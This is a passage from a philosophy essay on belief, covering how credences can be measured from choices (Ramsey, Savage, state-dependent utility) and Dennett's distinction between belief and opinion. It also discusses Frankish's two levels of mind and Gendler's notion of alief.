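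He began with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she is equally happy with a prize *x* for heads and *y* for tails, or with the prizes swapped. Ramsey took this to show that her credence in heads is 1/2. The coin can then be used to compare values. If she is indifferent between a toss for *a* or *d* and a toss for *b* or *c*, then, writing *u* for how much she values a prize,

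*u*(*a*) + *u*(*d*) = *u*(*b*) + *u*(*c*).

The difference in value between *a* and *b* therefore equals the difference between *c* and *d*. Enough comparisons like this give a scale of value, much as evenly spaced marks give a scale on a thermometer. Finally, suppose she is indifferent between a guaranteed *b* and a bet that pays *a* if it rains and *c* if it doesn't. If *a*, *b* and *c* are worth 10, 7 and 0 to her, her credence in rain is 0.7.

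Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, considers Ramsey's method in many ways still the best solution to the problem of measuring degrees of belief. The method assumes that people have credences and values that combine in a particular way, so it does not define belief by behaviour. But if it works, an observer could learn a person's credences and values from their choices.

### Two people who make the same bets

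An ice-cream seller has a credence of 1/2 in rain tomorrow. Rain would ruin her takings, so an extra pound would be worth twice as much to her if it rained. An accountant has a credence of 2/3 in rain, and a pound is worth the same to him whatever the weather.

Suppose someone offers each of them a small bet that pays *r* pounds if it rains and *d* pounds if it stays dry, where a negative number is a loss. The expected value of the bet to the seller is

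1/2 × 2*r* + 1/2 × *d* = *r* + *d*/2,

and to the accountant it is

2/3 × *r* + 1/3 × *d* = 2/3 × (*r* + *d*/2).

His figure is always two-thirds of hers, so they accept and refuse the same bets and rank all bets in the same order. Each would pay up to about 67 pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains. That price would be an accurate measure of the accountant's credence but not of the seller's.

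This can happen with any number of states of the world. Let *p*ᵢ be a person's credence in state *i*, and *u*ᵢ the value to her of what she gets in that state. Multiply each credence by any positive number *k*ᵢ, and let *K* be the sum of the results. Dividing by *K* makes the new credences add up to 1. Then divide the values in each state by the same *k*ᵢ:

*q*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / *K*, *v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ.

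When we multiply the new credences by the new values, each *k*ᵢ cancels out:

Σ *q*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = (1/*K*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

The expected value of every option is divided by the same number, so all preferences stay the same. We turn the seller into the accountant by using 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, which makes *K* equal to 3/2. Other numbers would give any credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1. The bets show only that both people think rain is possible and dry weather is possible. If someone's choices ignore what happens in a state, they don't show even whether she thinks that state is possible, because she may think it impossible or not care what she gets in it.

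### What Savage had to assume

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have ruled out the possibility that different sets of probabilities could explain the same preferences. He proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a unique set of probabilities with which she can be described as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an option. One axiom requires her to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state of the world. Another requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on.

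The seller satisfies both. She prefers two pounds to one in any weather, and she would rather bet on rain than on a dry day whether the prize is one pound or five. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that Savage's probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each outcome has the same value in every state. The axioms guarantee only that the order of outcomes stays the same. No bet can confirm the further assumption, since the seller and the accountant make the same bets. Ramsey's method needs it too, because someone may not care which of two parties wins an election and still find a pound more useful if one of them wins.

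The economist Robert Aumann gave Savage an example in a letter in 1971. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation would rather win money if she survives than if she dies, because money would mean little to him without her. His bets would make him seem more optimistic about the operation than he is.

Assuming constant value can give two different answers for the same person. Suppose a pound will be worth two dollars if party A wins the election and one dollar if party B wins. A voter is indifferent between a pound if A wins and a pound if B wins. If we assume that pounds have constant value, her credence that A will win is 1/2. But the first bet is also worth two dollars if A wins, and the second is worth one dollar if B wins. If we assume instead that dollars have constant value, her credence that A will win is 1/3. It would be odd if what she believed about the election depended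 on which currency we used. Baccelli gives a similar example, based on one by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane.

### Offering different choices

More bets on the weather won't distinguish the seller from the accountant, but some other choices might. The economist Jacques Drèze saw in 1961 that it can help if the person can influence the outcome. Imagine a tennis player who can win a match with probability 3/4 if she tries, and lose it with the same probability if she plays badly on purpose. Suppose she doesn't mind which she does. She would pay up to 75 pence for a ticket worth a pound if she wins, and the same for one worth a pound if she loses, because she would try or play badly to suit the ticket.

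Could we reinterpret her as we did the seller? We would have to multiply her credence in winning by some number *a* and her credence in losing by some number *b*. A pound after a win has a fixed value to her whichever ticket she holds, so the same *a* and *b* must work for both tickets. They must also leave each pair of credences adding up to 1, since rescaling the pairs differently would change how she ranks one ticket against the other. So

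3*a*/4 + *b*/4 = 1,
*a*/4 + 3*b*/4 = 1.

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves her credences unchanged. With more than two outcomes, there must be at least as many independent sets of probabilities as outcomes.

Baccelli shows that the same equations can work for someone who has no influence of this kind but doesn't maximise expected utility, though many decision theorists thought such influence was necessary for identifying credences from choices. Suppose a cautious person has no single credence in rain, only a range from 1/4 to 3/4, and judges each bet by whichever credence in the range makes it look worst. She would pay only 25 pence for a bet that returns a pound if it rains, and the same for one that returns a pound if it doesn't, so her choices would fix the range.

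However, her range may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as what she believes. An optimist with the same range, who judged each bet by the credence that made it look *best*, would pay the same prices as the tennis player, so an observer could not tell from the prices whether the player could influence the match. Both results also assume that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which bet the person has chosen. The results don't narrow the possibilities at all for someone who has a single credence, maximises expected utility and can't affect the weather.

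### Using what the bettor has seen

Bennett and Stalnaker used what an animal has perceived to choose between interpretations of its behaviour, and we can do the same for people. If the seller and the accountant have both seen only a forecast giving a 50 per cent chance of rain, we would expect the seller's credence but need to explain the accountant's. He may distrust forecasters or have noticed the clouds. Knowing what evidence people have makes some interpretations much less likely, but only if we assume that their credences roughly match it.

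Watching how their bets change doesn't reveal that their credences differ. Suppose a falling barometer is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day, and both of them see one. The seller's odds on rain go from 1:1 to 3:1, so her credence becomes 3/4. The accountant's odds go from 2:1 to 6:1, so his becomes 6/7. But a pound is still worth twice as much to the seller if it rains, so she bets as if her odds were 6:1. Because the evidence triples both their odds, their bets still match, and each would now pay about 86 pence for the ticket.

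### Preferring the simpler interpretation

Suppose the accountant asks the seller to bet for him, and she cares about his winnings equally in all weathers. She would pay only 50 pence of his money for a ticket worth a pound if it rains. To maintain that her credence in rain is 2/3, we would have to suppose that she cares half as much about his winnings when it rains as when it doesn't. It is simpler to suppose that her credence is 1/2 and that she bets differently for herself because, as an ice cream seller, she needs money more when it rains.

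Simplicity helps here because the observer has two kinds of choice to explain. When there was only one kind, as with the voter, the simplest interpretation depended on the currency. Putnam, too, relied on simplicity only after the scientists had plenty of evidence from the X-worlders' brains.

In *The Dispositional Analysis*, another of his Gifford Lectures, H. H. Price counts hope, fear, surprise and the conclusions people draw as signs of belief, alongside action. He describes a man who says a college quadrangle is square, then walks round it two minutes later and isn't surprised to find one side three yards longer than the next. We would doubt he had believed what he said, or suspect he was half asleep. A dry day should surprise the accountant a little more than the seller, but the gap between credences of 2/3 and 1/2 is probably too small for an observer to see the difference in their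 reactions.

The observer could also ask people for their credences. The decision theorist Robert Nau concluded that we cannot extract credences from choices and have only people's unsupported word for them. Their word is useful evidence if they are sincere, but paying for accurate answers brings back the problem. A payment scheme that rewards honesty when money has constant value would reward the seller for answering 2/3 if it paid her in pounds.

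The two people can still differ before anyone finds a test for the difference. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that descriptions of a person can imply exactly the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The seller and the accountant would give different sincere answers and different advice to a friend. With enough such evidence, an observer could reasonably conclude that the seller's credence is nearer 1/2 than 2/3. Deciding between 0.50 and 0.52 would be harder, because a slight difference in how much she cares about her friend on wet days would account for the same advice. At that level of detail, Dennett and Davidson may be right that no further fact settles which interpretation is correct, since few people's expectations about the weather are that precise.

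## Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion

Daniel Dennett thought that speaking often makes people more definite than they were before. In *True Believers* (1981), he gives the example of a diner who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. Similarly, if someone presses the ice-cream seller for her exact credence in rain, she may say "0.52", although nothing that guided her bets was so precise.

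The diner would be happy with any normal helping. If he answers "two hundred" when asked how many he wants, a plate of 190 no longer matches his order, though he would enjoy it just as much. The question is absurd, but Dennett thinks we accept similar ones every day without noticing. A man who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy may have started out only hungry and fond of eggs. Nobody could have discovered such a specific desire by watching him. But if he is a man of his word, once he has announced it he has an interest in getting exactly what he ordered.

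Beliefs can become more specific in the same way. *Would You Believe That?* (Olsen, 2014) describes someone who can judge the time from the position of the sun. His sense of how much daylight is left may be good enough to get him home before dark, but it is not in hours and minutes. If a companion without this skill asks him the time, he has to convert this sense into a clock time such as "ten past four".

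A man in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett wonders whether anyone could really have believed that rabbits are birds, and says it would take a bit of a story to persuade us. Someone who believed it would presumably expect rabbits to lay eggs, and the man in the bar probably didn't. But he had bet on the sentence "Rabbits are birds", and he was annoyed to learn that it was false.

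Dennett called a commitment of this kind an opinion. In a note to *True Believers* he describes opinions as roughly "states of betting on the truth of a particular, formulated sentence". The bet is usually a metaphor, though in the bar it was real. He thought that people who found it implausible that most of anyone's beliefs are true were probably thinking of opinions. Even if the Greek philosopher Democritus was wrong in every claim he made about physics, he still knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals, and his senses gave him true beliefs all day. His physics consisted of opinions, and forgetting it would hardly have changed what he expected from one moment to the next.

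### The intentional stance

Dennett's account of belief starts from prediction and does not mention sentences. A cook who uses simple physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner is taking what Dennett calls the physical stance. To predict when an alarm clock will ring, it is easier to ignore what the clock is made of and assume that it will work as designed. This is the design stance, and it fails when the clock can't work as designed, for example because somebody has filled it with liquid helium.

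An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer first works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation. As a first approximation, this is every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The observer then works out what the agent ought to want, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true ones. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a bar stool may be right that he is in a bar, that there is a stool in front of him and that he seems to see a snake on it.

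This procedure works on people, most other mammals and, more crudely, clams, which keep their shells shut while they "believe" there is danger nearby. It also works on a chess program, which you can predict won't take your knight if you assume it "knows" that it would then lose its rook and "wants" to avoid this. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so treating the program as a rational player greatly narrows the possibilities. For Dennett, any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

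Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, although his account seems to count far too many things as believers. A lecturer could "predict" that the lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes it because the lecturer already knew that it would not move, and made up beliefs and desires to fit.

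Robert Nozick raised a more difficult problem. Suppose Martians could predict every movement of our bodies from physics alone. They would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat, so we might be believers only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, but they would not understand what he had done unless they saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Or suppose a woman on the phone repeats her husband's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and then tells him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and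 a bottle in it, but a Martian would have to calculate the car's route, including each time the driver braked.

An observer can therefore choose whether to adopt the stance, but not how well it works. Dennett thinks success comes in degrees, and the thermostat is close to the bottom. We might credit it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but even this is generous. If we connected the device to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed in just the same way, so very little about it ties its states to heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye to spot shivering people, ears so that someone can tell it about the cold, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without changing inside, and it makes more sense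 to say that its states are about heat and this particular room. He thinks there is no point at which it suddenly becomes a real believer.

Jonathan Bennett used belief and desire to explain animal behaviour much as Dennett does, but he would deny that the simple thermostat has beliefs. A chemical explanation of an animal's movements is usually deeper and more exact than one that mentions beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) argues that we are entitled to explain behaviour by beliefs only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That description covers all its feeding, so saying that the creature believes food is near adds nothing. Another animal might find food by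 different sights and smells, and get it sometimes by digging and sometimes by climbing. These episodes are alike in that each time there was something the animal could do to get food, and it did something likely to work.

Bennett's rule for deciding what an animal believes applies the same condition, and it works for desires too. A monkey that calls when it sees a leopard may want the others to think there is a leopard nearby, or may only want them to climb a tree. Bennett would credit it with the more complicated desire only if it also called when the others could use the information in ways other than climbing.

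A simple thermostat fails Bennett's unity condition, because one rule about temperature and a switch covers everything it does. Dennett's improved version might well pass, so the two disagree mainly about the simplest cases. Bennett's approach seems better there, because it gives a reason to exclude the simple thermostat. Dennett calls it a degenerate case, but his definition doesn't specify when a case is too degenerate to count. Bennett also thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance", because it makes him sound as if he thinks we can attribute beliefs however we like.

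### How people make up their minds

Dennett introduced his distinction between belief and opinion in "How to Change Your Mind", which he wrote in 1977 and included in his collection *Brainstorms* (1978). In his sense of the terms, a clam may have beliefs but has no opinions. The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1971 distinguished ordinary belief from what he called assent. On de Sousa's view, ordinary belief comes in degrees, and people share it with animals and infants. Assent is something a person does, and it yields a plain yes or no.

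Olsen illustrates this with a woman who sees a streak in the night and is 90 per cent sure it was a cat. That confidence is enough for almost any purpose, including telling friends about it afterwards. Then one of them, who perhaps knows that a civet has escaped from the local zoo, asks if she is absolutely certain it was a cat. She has to think about what she saw, consider what else it could have been and decide whether to commit herself. She may end up exactly as confident as before, but she has now either endorsed the sentence "It was a cat" or declined to.

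People have no formula for how much confidence is enough to accept a claim as true. Dennett wrote that the process leading up to such a choice is not "apparently algorithmic" and that eventually people stop deliberating "and leap". De Sousa called the leap assent but had no name for the resulting state of mind, which Dennett called "opinion".

In Dennett's account, people make up their minds by endorsing a sentence, and they change their minds by changing an opinion. A dog that finds the park gate locked will stop trying to go in that way. Its belief has changed, but it has not changed its mind in Dennett's sense, because it never endorsed anything. A woman who has argued for years that prisons do no good, and now says that some of them do, has changed her mind because she has stopped endorsing one sentence and now endorses another. Social pressure often leads people to form an opinion. If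 someone at dinner asks her what she thinks of the new mayor, for example, she has to put a vague dislike into words and stand by them.

Words make this possible because they are fixed and separate, unlike the situations they describe. Venturelli (2005), in *Clark sobre creencias y opiniones*, connects the leap with a 1993 paper in which Dennett argued that people who label their experiences create a new class of objects, the labels themselves, which they can easily recognise and combine in endless ways. Calling the streak a cat replaces a complicated impression with a simple label, and this loss of detail makes assent a leap.

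The philosopher Andy Clark objected that Dennett expected language to explain too much. If opinions come from language and beliefs need only predictable behaviour, the theory leaves an unexplained gap between animals and people. It also groups frogs with chimpanzees, although most of us are readier to say that chimpanzees have beliefs. Clark would distinguish creatures by how flexibly they can reuse information they already have, and would treat language as a result of that ability. Venturelli replies that Dennett meant the distinction between belief and opinion to separate a theory of what mental states are about from a theory of consciousness. That may be a fair account of Dennett's aims, but Clark is right that many differences between frogs and chimpanzees have nothing to do with sentences. A theory of belief should explain those differences, though a theory of opinion does not have to.

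The lecture notes *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism* put the distinction more simply, calling implicit beliefs "beliefs" and explicit ones "opinions". John believes that sheep do not dissolve in water, although he has never thought about it. If someone asks him whether sheep are mammals and he says yes, he now has an opinion. This is a useful introduction, but being aware of something is not the same as endorsing a sentence about it. A driver who sees the lorry ahead slow down is aware of it, and she brakes without endorsing any sentence. She can also have a firm opinion about speed limits without thinking about it at the time.

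### Why conduct follows belief

Dennett held that beliefs and desires predict conduct directly, while opinions appear mainly in what people say. In a passage Venturelli quotes, he says a person's behaviour agrees with her beliefs "automatically", because that is how we identify beliefs and actions, so he was not presenting the link between belief and behaviour as a discovery about people. An observer using the intentional stance attributes whatever beliefs and desires best predict what the person does. If she regularly acts against a supposed belief, the observer has probably picked the wrong belief or the wrong desire.

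A person's opinion predicts that she will say a certain sentence if she is asked and answers honestly, and that she will defend it in an argument. It predicts the rest of her behaviour only as far as it matches her beliefs. It usually does, since most people who say the shop is shut also believe it. But someone can adopt an opinion without coming to believe it, or her beliefs can change slowly while she goes on endorsing the same sentence.

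Dennett used the distinction between belief and opinion to explain weakness of will. Suppose that a smoker sincerely says she would be better off without a cigarette this evening, and then lights one. Such cases have puzzled philosophers who think that people do what they judge best. As Toribio summarises Dennett's account in her review of *Mind and Supermind*, weakness of will depends on the fact that the beliefs implied by a person's pattern of action can conflict with the ones she endorses in words. The smoker has endorsed a sentence about what would be best, but different beliefs and desires best explain what she does. A dog that steals a sausage after being told not to cannot be weak-willed in this way, because it has never endorsed a sentence about what it should do.

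The gap between belief and opinion can also explain some self-deception. A shopkeeper might tell his family, and himself, that his business is doing well, yet leave letters from the bank unopened and change the subject when his accountant mentions the overdraft. If he believed that the business was doing well, he would have no reason to avoid the letters. He seems to believe that it is in trouble while holding the opinion that it is not. He differs from a liar, who would not also tell himself that the business was doing well.

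Davidson explained such cases by supposing that the mind has partly separate compartments, each internally consistent. Other philosophers have tried to avoid these divisions, and *Rationality, Folk Psychology* argues instead for relaxing the assumption that people are rational. If Dennett is right, the shopkeeper's mind need not be divided, because one person can hold a belief and an opinion that conflict, just as he can expect rain and have a bet on sunshine.

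But the explanation has limits. The smoker may also buy nicotine gum, hide her cigarettes from herself and feel guilty the next morning. To predict all this, an observer would have to say that she *believes* smoking is bad for her. Her belief and her opinion would then agree, and her problem would be that she wants a cigarette now more than she wants to be healthy later. The shopkeeper might also behave inconsistently, avoiding the letters but still booking an expensive holiday. In *True Believers*, Dennett accepts that in cases of self-deception the intentional stance does not clearly determine what a person believes, and that there may then be no further fact to find. The shopkeeper might therefore have a definite opinion even if nothing determines what he believes.

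### Sentences in the head

Eliminativists, such as the philosopher Paul Churchland, have argued that beliefs do not exist. They regard everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a primitive theory of how the brain works, which science may discard as it discarded other false theories. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a version of the argument that applies to neural networks. We ordinarily assume that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that a particular belief can cause a particular action. They described a small network that had learned to classify sentences like "Dogs have fur" as true or false. No separate part of the network stored any one sentence. They argued that if brains are like this, beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about do not exist.

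In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) replied to these writers and their critics. He thought that attributing beliefs is more a craft than a theory, and that children pick it up largely without learning explicit laws. People have theories about the craft, and those can be false. An analogy from the lecture notes is a pilot who flies well but misunderstands what keeps the plane in the air. Even if neuroscience showed that our theory of belief was wrong, we would still be very good at predicting what our friends will do.

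The other part of Dennett's answer draws on the distinction between belief and opinion. Opinions are separate items, because people take them up and drop them one sentence at a time. If philosophers think mainly about opinions, they will expect every belief to be a sentence stored in the brain, and the eliminativist will point out that the brain seems to contain no such sentences. Dennett would accept that it may not contain them, but deny that this matters to belief. When we say a woman believes there is milk in the fridge, we are describing a pattern in her behaviour that many different internal arrangements could produce. He mocked Jerry Fodor's idea of an inner language by comparing it to a folk theory that a cold is a large collection of sneezes, some of which escape.

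Dennett illustrated a problem for eliminativists with a story about an imaginary people whose way of saying "I'm tired" is literally "I have fatigues". A visiting scientist tells them that fatigues don't exist, and they suggest that he run round the block a few times. He knows what it is to be tired, but he can't say that he is tired in their language without mentioning fatigues. A scientist who says "I don't believe there are beliefs" is in much the same position.

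In *True Believers*, Dennett says that he expects some loose version of Fodor's hypothesis, that the brain contains sentence-like representations, to prove correct. The number of situations a brain has to deal with grows explosively as its abilities increase, and the only solution anyone has worked out in any detail is a system that builds complex representations out of reusable parts, as human language does. But Dennett objects to philosophers who think that the hypothesis *must* be correct because people have beliefs. There is no serious doubt that people behave in patterns we can predict by attributing beliefs to them, but the further claim that the brain contains a matching pattern of sentence-like parts could be false.

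### Opinion and acceptance

An opinion resembles acceptance, since people can adopt either voluntarily. But a person can accept something without being committed to its truth. The philosopher L. J. Cohen, who did most to develop the idea of acceptance, used the example of a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent and plans the defence on that premise, even if she finds it incredible. She need not hold the opinion that he is innocent, because she hasn't committed herself to the truth of the sentence "He is innocent".

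Michael Bratman, who described the person checking the ladder, emphasised that acceptance can vary with what someone is doing. Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club thinks sixty people will join next year. The courts cost £1,500, so a fee of £25 would cover them. To be cautious, she assumes in her budget that only fifty will join, and sets the fee at £30. If a friend offered a prize for the best guess at the membership, she would say sixty. She accepts a lower number for the budget than for the guess, but her opinion is the same in both cases.

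A person can also have an opinion without much acceptance. A man may hold strong views on foreign policy and defend them every week in the pub without ever using them as premises in deciding what to do. In such cases, Dennett's picture of opinions as a matter of speech seems about right.

### Keith Frankish's two levels

The picture is less convincing for the treasurer. She used words and figures to multiply the fee by a number of members, and the result led her to charge people £30. In *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish complains that Dennett treats opinion as "something of a cognitive side-show" and gives it no direct role in reasoning and action. Frankish's own theory has two levels, the basic mind and the "supermind". The basic mind consists of non-conscious beliefs that come in degrees, which people form passively and without words. The supermind contains conscious, all-or-nothing beliefs,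 which people can form actively and often express in language. Frankish builds on Cohen's idea of acceptance by identifying these conscious beliefs with policies of using certain propositions as premises.

Frankish then has to explain how such a policy can affect action. If credences and desires already determine what a person will do, all-or-nothing belief seems to add nothing. His solution appeals to our attitudes towards the policy. Suppose the treasurer decides that sixty people will join, and this time is not especially cautious about the budget.

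1. She adopts a policy of using "Sixty people will join" as a premise.
2. In her basic mind, she is now confident that she has adopted this policy, and she wants to stick to it.
3. When she comes to set the fee, that belief and desire lead her to reason from the premise, and she concludes that £25 will be enough.
4. They also lead her to act on the conclusion, so she charges £25.

The fee has two good explanations. She charged £25 because she thought that sixty people would join, and also because she wanted to stick to her policy and believed that this required charging £25. Frankish says that the two explanations are compatible because the supermind is "realised" in the basic mind, meaning that a person needs only the right non-conscious beliefs and desires to have the conscious belief.

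This gives Frankish a different account of weakness of will. As Hutto explains in his 2007 review of *Mind and Supermind*, the smoker has adopted the goal of giving up, but tonight she wants a cigarette more than she wants to keep to that goal. She breaks a commitment but does nothing irrational at the basic level. The shopkeeper has a policy of judging by the evidence, but he doesn't apply it to the bank's letters because his non-conscious desire to protect himself is stronger than his desire for the truth. This account explains the smoker's gum and guilt better than Dennett's does, because her commitment can influence much of her behaviour even if it doesn't stop her smoking on a particular evening.

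Frankish's account also makes a stronger assumption about the basic mind, that it has real beliefs and desires. Hutto doubts that it has any, since talking as if it did may just be a habit of interpretation, like treating a thermostat as a believer. Frankish also needs some of these beliefs to be sophisticated, because the treasurer must have non-conscious beliefs about her own policies. Rats may well have non-conscious beliefs about where food is, but it is less clear that people have them about which premises they have decided to use.

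Toribio thinks that Frankish exaggerates his differences with Dennett. Like Frankish, Dennett described the conscious mind as a kind of program that runs on the brain thanks to language, and his account may be able to explain conscious reasoning. He could say that the treasurer's arithmetic changed what she believed, and that her new belief then guided her action. That may be so, but he would be conceding that opinions can do more than produce speech, because she could not have worked out the fee without using sentences.

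### Are there really two kinds?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber also thinks the word "belief" covers two psychological categories, which he calls intuitive and reflective beliefs. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, he compares it to the word "jade", which people use for two minerals that look alike but differ chemically. The comparison works only if the properties that distinguish the two categories occur together, as the chemical properties of each mineral do.

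Murphy, in his 2005 review of *Mind and Supermind*, argues that the same state can have features from both of the lists Frankish uses to distinguish two kinds of belief. For Frankish, conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing and non-conscious ones come in degrees. But people can feel their confidence in a belief fall when they hear a good objection and rise again when they think of a reply. They also attribute all-or-nothing beliefs to others without supposing that those beliefs are conscious. We might say that a man thinks his father preferred his brother, though the man has never admitted it to himself. Murphy proposes instead that our everyday concept of belief isn't clearly defined.

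All-or-nothing belief also leads to a well-known paradox. Suppose an author makes 300 independent claims in a book and has a credence of 0.99 in each. Her credence that all of them are true should be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If high confidence in a claim is enough for all-or-nothing belief, a writer who is highly confident of each claim in her book believes them all, yet she should be nearly certain that at least one is false. Frankish accepts that we have to live with this tension. Murphy asks why, in that case, we should not keep only the credences and do without all-or-nothing belief.

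One reason is that an author's credences don't show which claims she has committed herself to defending. She has published these 300 claims, and she will have to support or withdraw any that a critic attacks. She would never put her name to some other claims, even though her credence in them is 0.99. Dennett's distinction requires only this commitment. The underlying confidence need not be conscious, and a person can endorse a sentence about probability, such as "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain", as firmly as any other. Murphy's objections therefore count more heavily against the claim that the mind has two complete systems than against a distinction between endorsing a sentence and being in a state that guides conduct. Many states will still be hard to classify. The treasurer's view about next year's membership, for example, is plainly both endorsed and a guide to conduct.

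### Paying for an opinion

If forming an opinion is something people do, a reward might seem to produce an opinion more easily than a belief. Hume argued that belief cannot consist in adding an idea to those already in the mind, because the mind has command over all its ideas. H. H. Price notes in his Gifford Lectures that this was part of Hume's case that belief is involuntary. Forming an opinion, however, does seem to involve adding one's endorsement to a sentence one has in mind.

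But people can endorse a sentence as true only if they take it to be true, so Alston's half-billion could not buy either the opinion or the belief that the United States is a colony. A woman who backed the sentence for the money would be in the position of Cohen's lawyer. Frankish's theory has a similar result, because he counts a policy as a belief only if the person is highly confident of the proposition, and she has almost no confidence in this one.

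A reward could have more effect when a person's evidence is mixed. Suppose a television station pays a commentator for a firm prediction of an election result, and the fee is the same whichever candidate she names. Her credence that the mayor will win is 0.6, and without the fee she would have formed no opinion. She considers the question a final time, makes up her mind and says that the mayor will win. The fee gave her a reason to form an opinion now, in words that suit television, but she chose the candidate on her evidence. She might sincerely defend the prediction for weeks while her credence stayed at 0.6. If the station paid extra for predicting that the challenger would win, it would probably get that prediction, but it would have much less reason to think the prediction was her opinion.

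Reinforcement may affect opinions more than beliefs, because other people can hear the sentence they are rewarding. A firm opinion can mark someone as a loyal member of a party or make her look decisive. If her friends are friendlier to her whenever she says that the mayor is corrupt, she may come to say it readily, repeat it to herself and collect arguments for it, until she would endorse it whoever she was with. If she is wrong but never deals with the mayor, nothing in her daily life will correct her, whereas a mistake about where she left her car would be corrected when she went to fetch it.

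Her friends would have trouble telling whether their approval had changed her opinion or only her speech. They would learn more from what she says when they are not around, or from whether she still uses the mayor's corruption as a premise when it leads to a conclusion they would dislike. Even if both tests suggest that her opinion has changed, her beliefs may not have. If the mayor's office owed her a refund, she might wait for it calmly, expecting to be paid in full.

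## Sincere statements that conduct contradicts

A woman sincerely calls the mayor corrupt, yet calmly waits for his office to refund her. Dennett would say that her opinion differs from her belief. Philosophers who don't draw that distinction have to decide whether her words or her conduct show what she believes. They have argued about this mainly through two examples: a tourist who trembles on a glass walkway that she says is safe, and a professor who says that all races are equally intelligent but doesn't react to her students as if they were.

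### A glass floor over the Grand Canyon

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, over a drop of thousands of feet. In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) quotes a reporter who saw a woman there clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the middle. Suppose another visitor does walk to the middle, trembling all the way, but says sincerely that the walkway is perfectly safe.

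Gendler thinks this visitor believes what she says. She would hardly step out over such a drop if she had any doubt about the glass. She would also bet that it will hold and draw the usual conclusions from its safety, such as that her friends can follow her. If her child were in danger on the far side, she would cross, certain that the glass would hold, and she would still shudder. Her trembling is therefore not a response to a small risk.

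To explain the trembling, Gendler introduced the term "alief" for an automatic, associative response that can conflict with what a person believes. The sight of the drop sets off fear and a readiness to back away, and the three form a single response. A belief that the floor was weak would make the visitor back away only if she also wanted to live, but an alief prepares her to move without requiring a desire. We rarely notice our aliefs because most of them agree with our beliefs, as when we step onto a wooden porch. Some are useful because they conflict with our beliefs. A person who sets her watch five minutes fast may hurry when she looks at it, although she knows the real time.

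Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, counts the Skywalk among cases in which people's words point to one belief and their other behaviour to its opposite. He argues that since speech and action can conflict, only one of them can be part of what belief is, and he chooses action. The visitor's trembling suggests that she believes she is in danger, but her actions don't clearly favour that belief, because she chose to walk out onto the Skywalk. The woman holding on to the guard is a better candidate for that belief, especially if she would refuse to let go whatever anyone offered her.

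The work of Eric Mandelbaum, a representationalist, suggests that the visitor has contradictory beliefs. In "Against Alief" (2013) he argued that if an alief represents the walkway as dangerous, it is hard to distinguish from a belief, and if it is only a chain of associations, it can't explain the behaviour that Gendler wants it to explain. Mandelbaum also holds that people automatically believe whatever they think of, and that rejecting a thought takes further effort. On that theory, the sight of the drop could make the visitor believe that she is about to fall while she still believes that the glass will hold. He would then have to explain why the first belief affects her so little that she might well stop to buy the $20 souvenir photograph.

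Perhaps the visitor half-believes that she is in danger, since neither a plain yes nor a plain no fits both her words and her trembling. H. H. Price used "half-belief" for a state that a person drops when circumstances change. He described a man who steps off the pavement into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without worrying when he is late for a train. Gendler replies that the visitor can't drop her fear as the man drops his superstition, because it would persist even if she were hurrying to save her child.

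### Sugar from a bottle marked "cyanide"

Gendler took much of her evidence from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who has spent decades studying people's reluctance to touch things they know are harmless. For example, well-educated adults don't want to eat chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces or soup from a brand-new bedpan.

In 1986 Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff reported an experiment in which people watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop packet into two clean bottles. Each participant then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". According to *Head versus heart*, a later paper on these studies, most participants were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide. They admitted this even though it might have embarrassed them.

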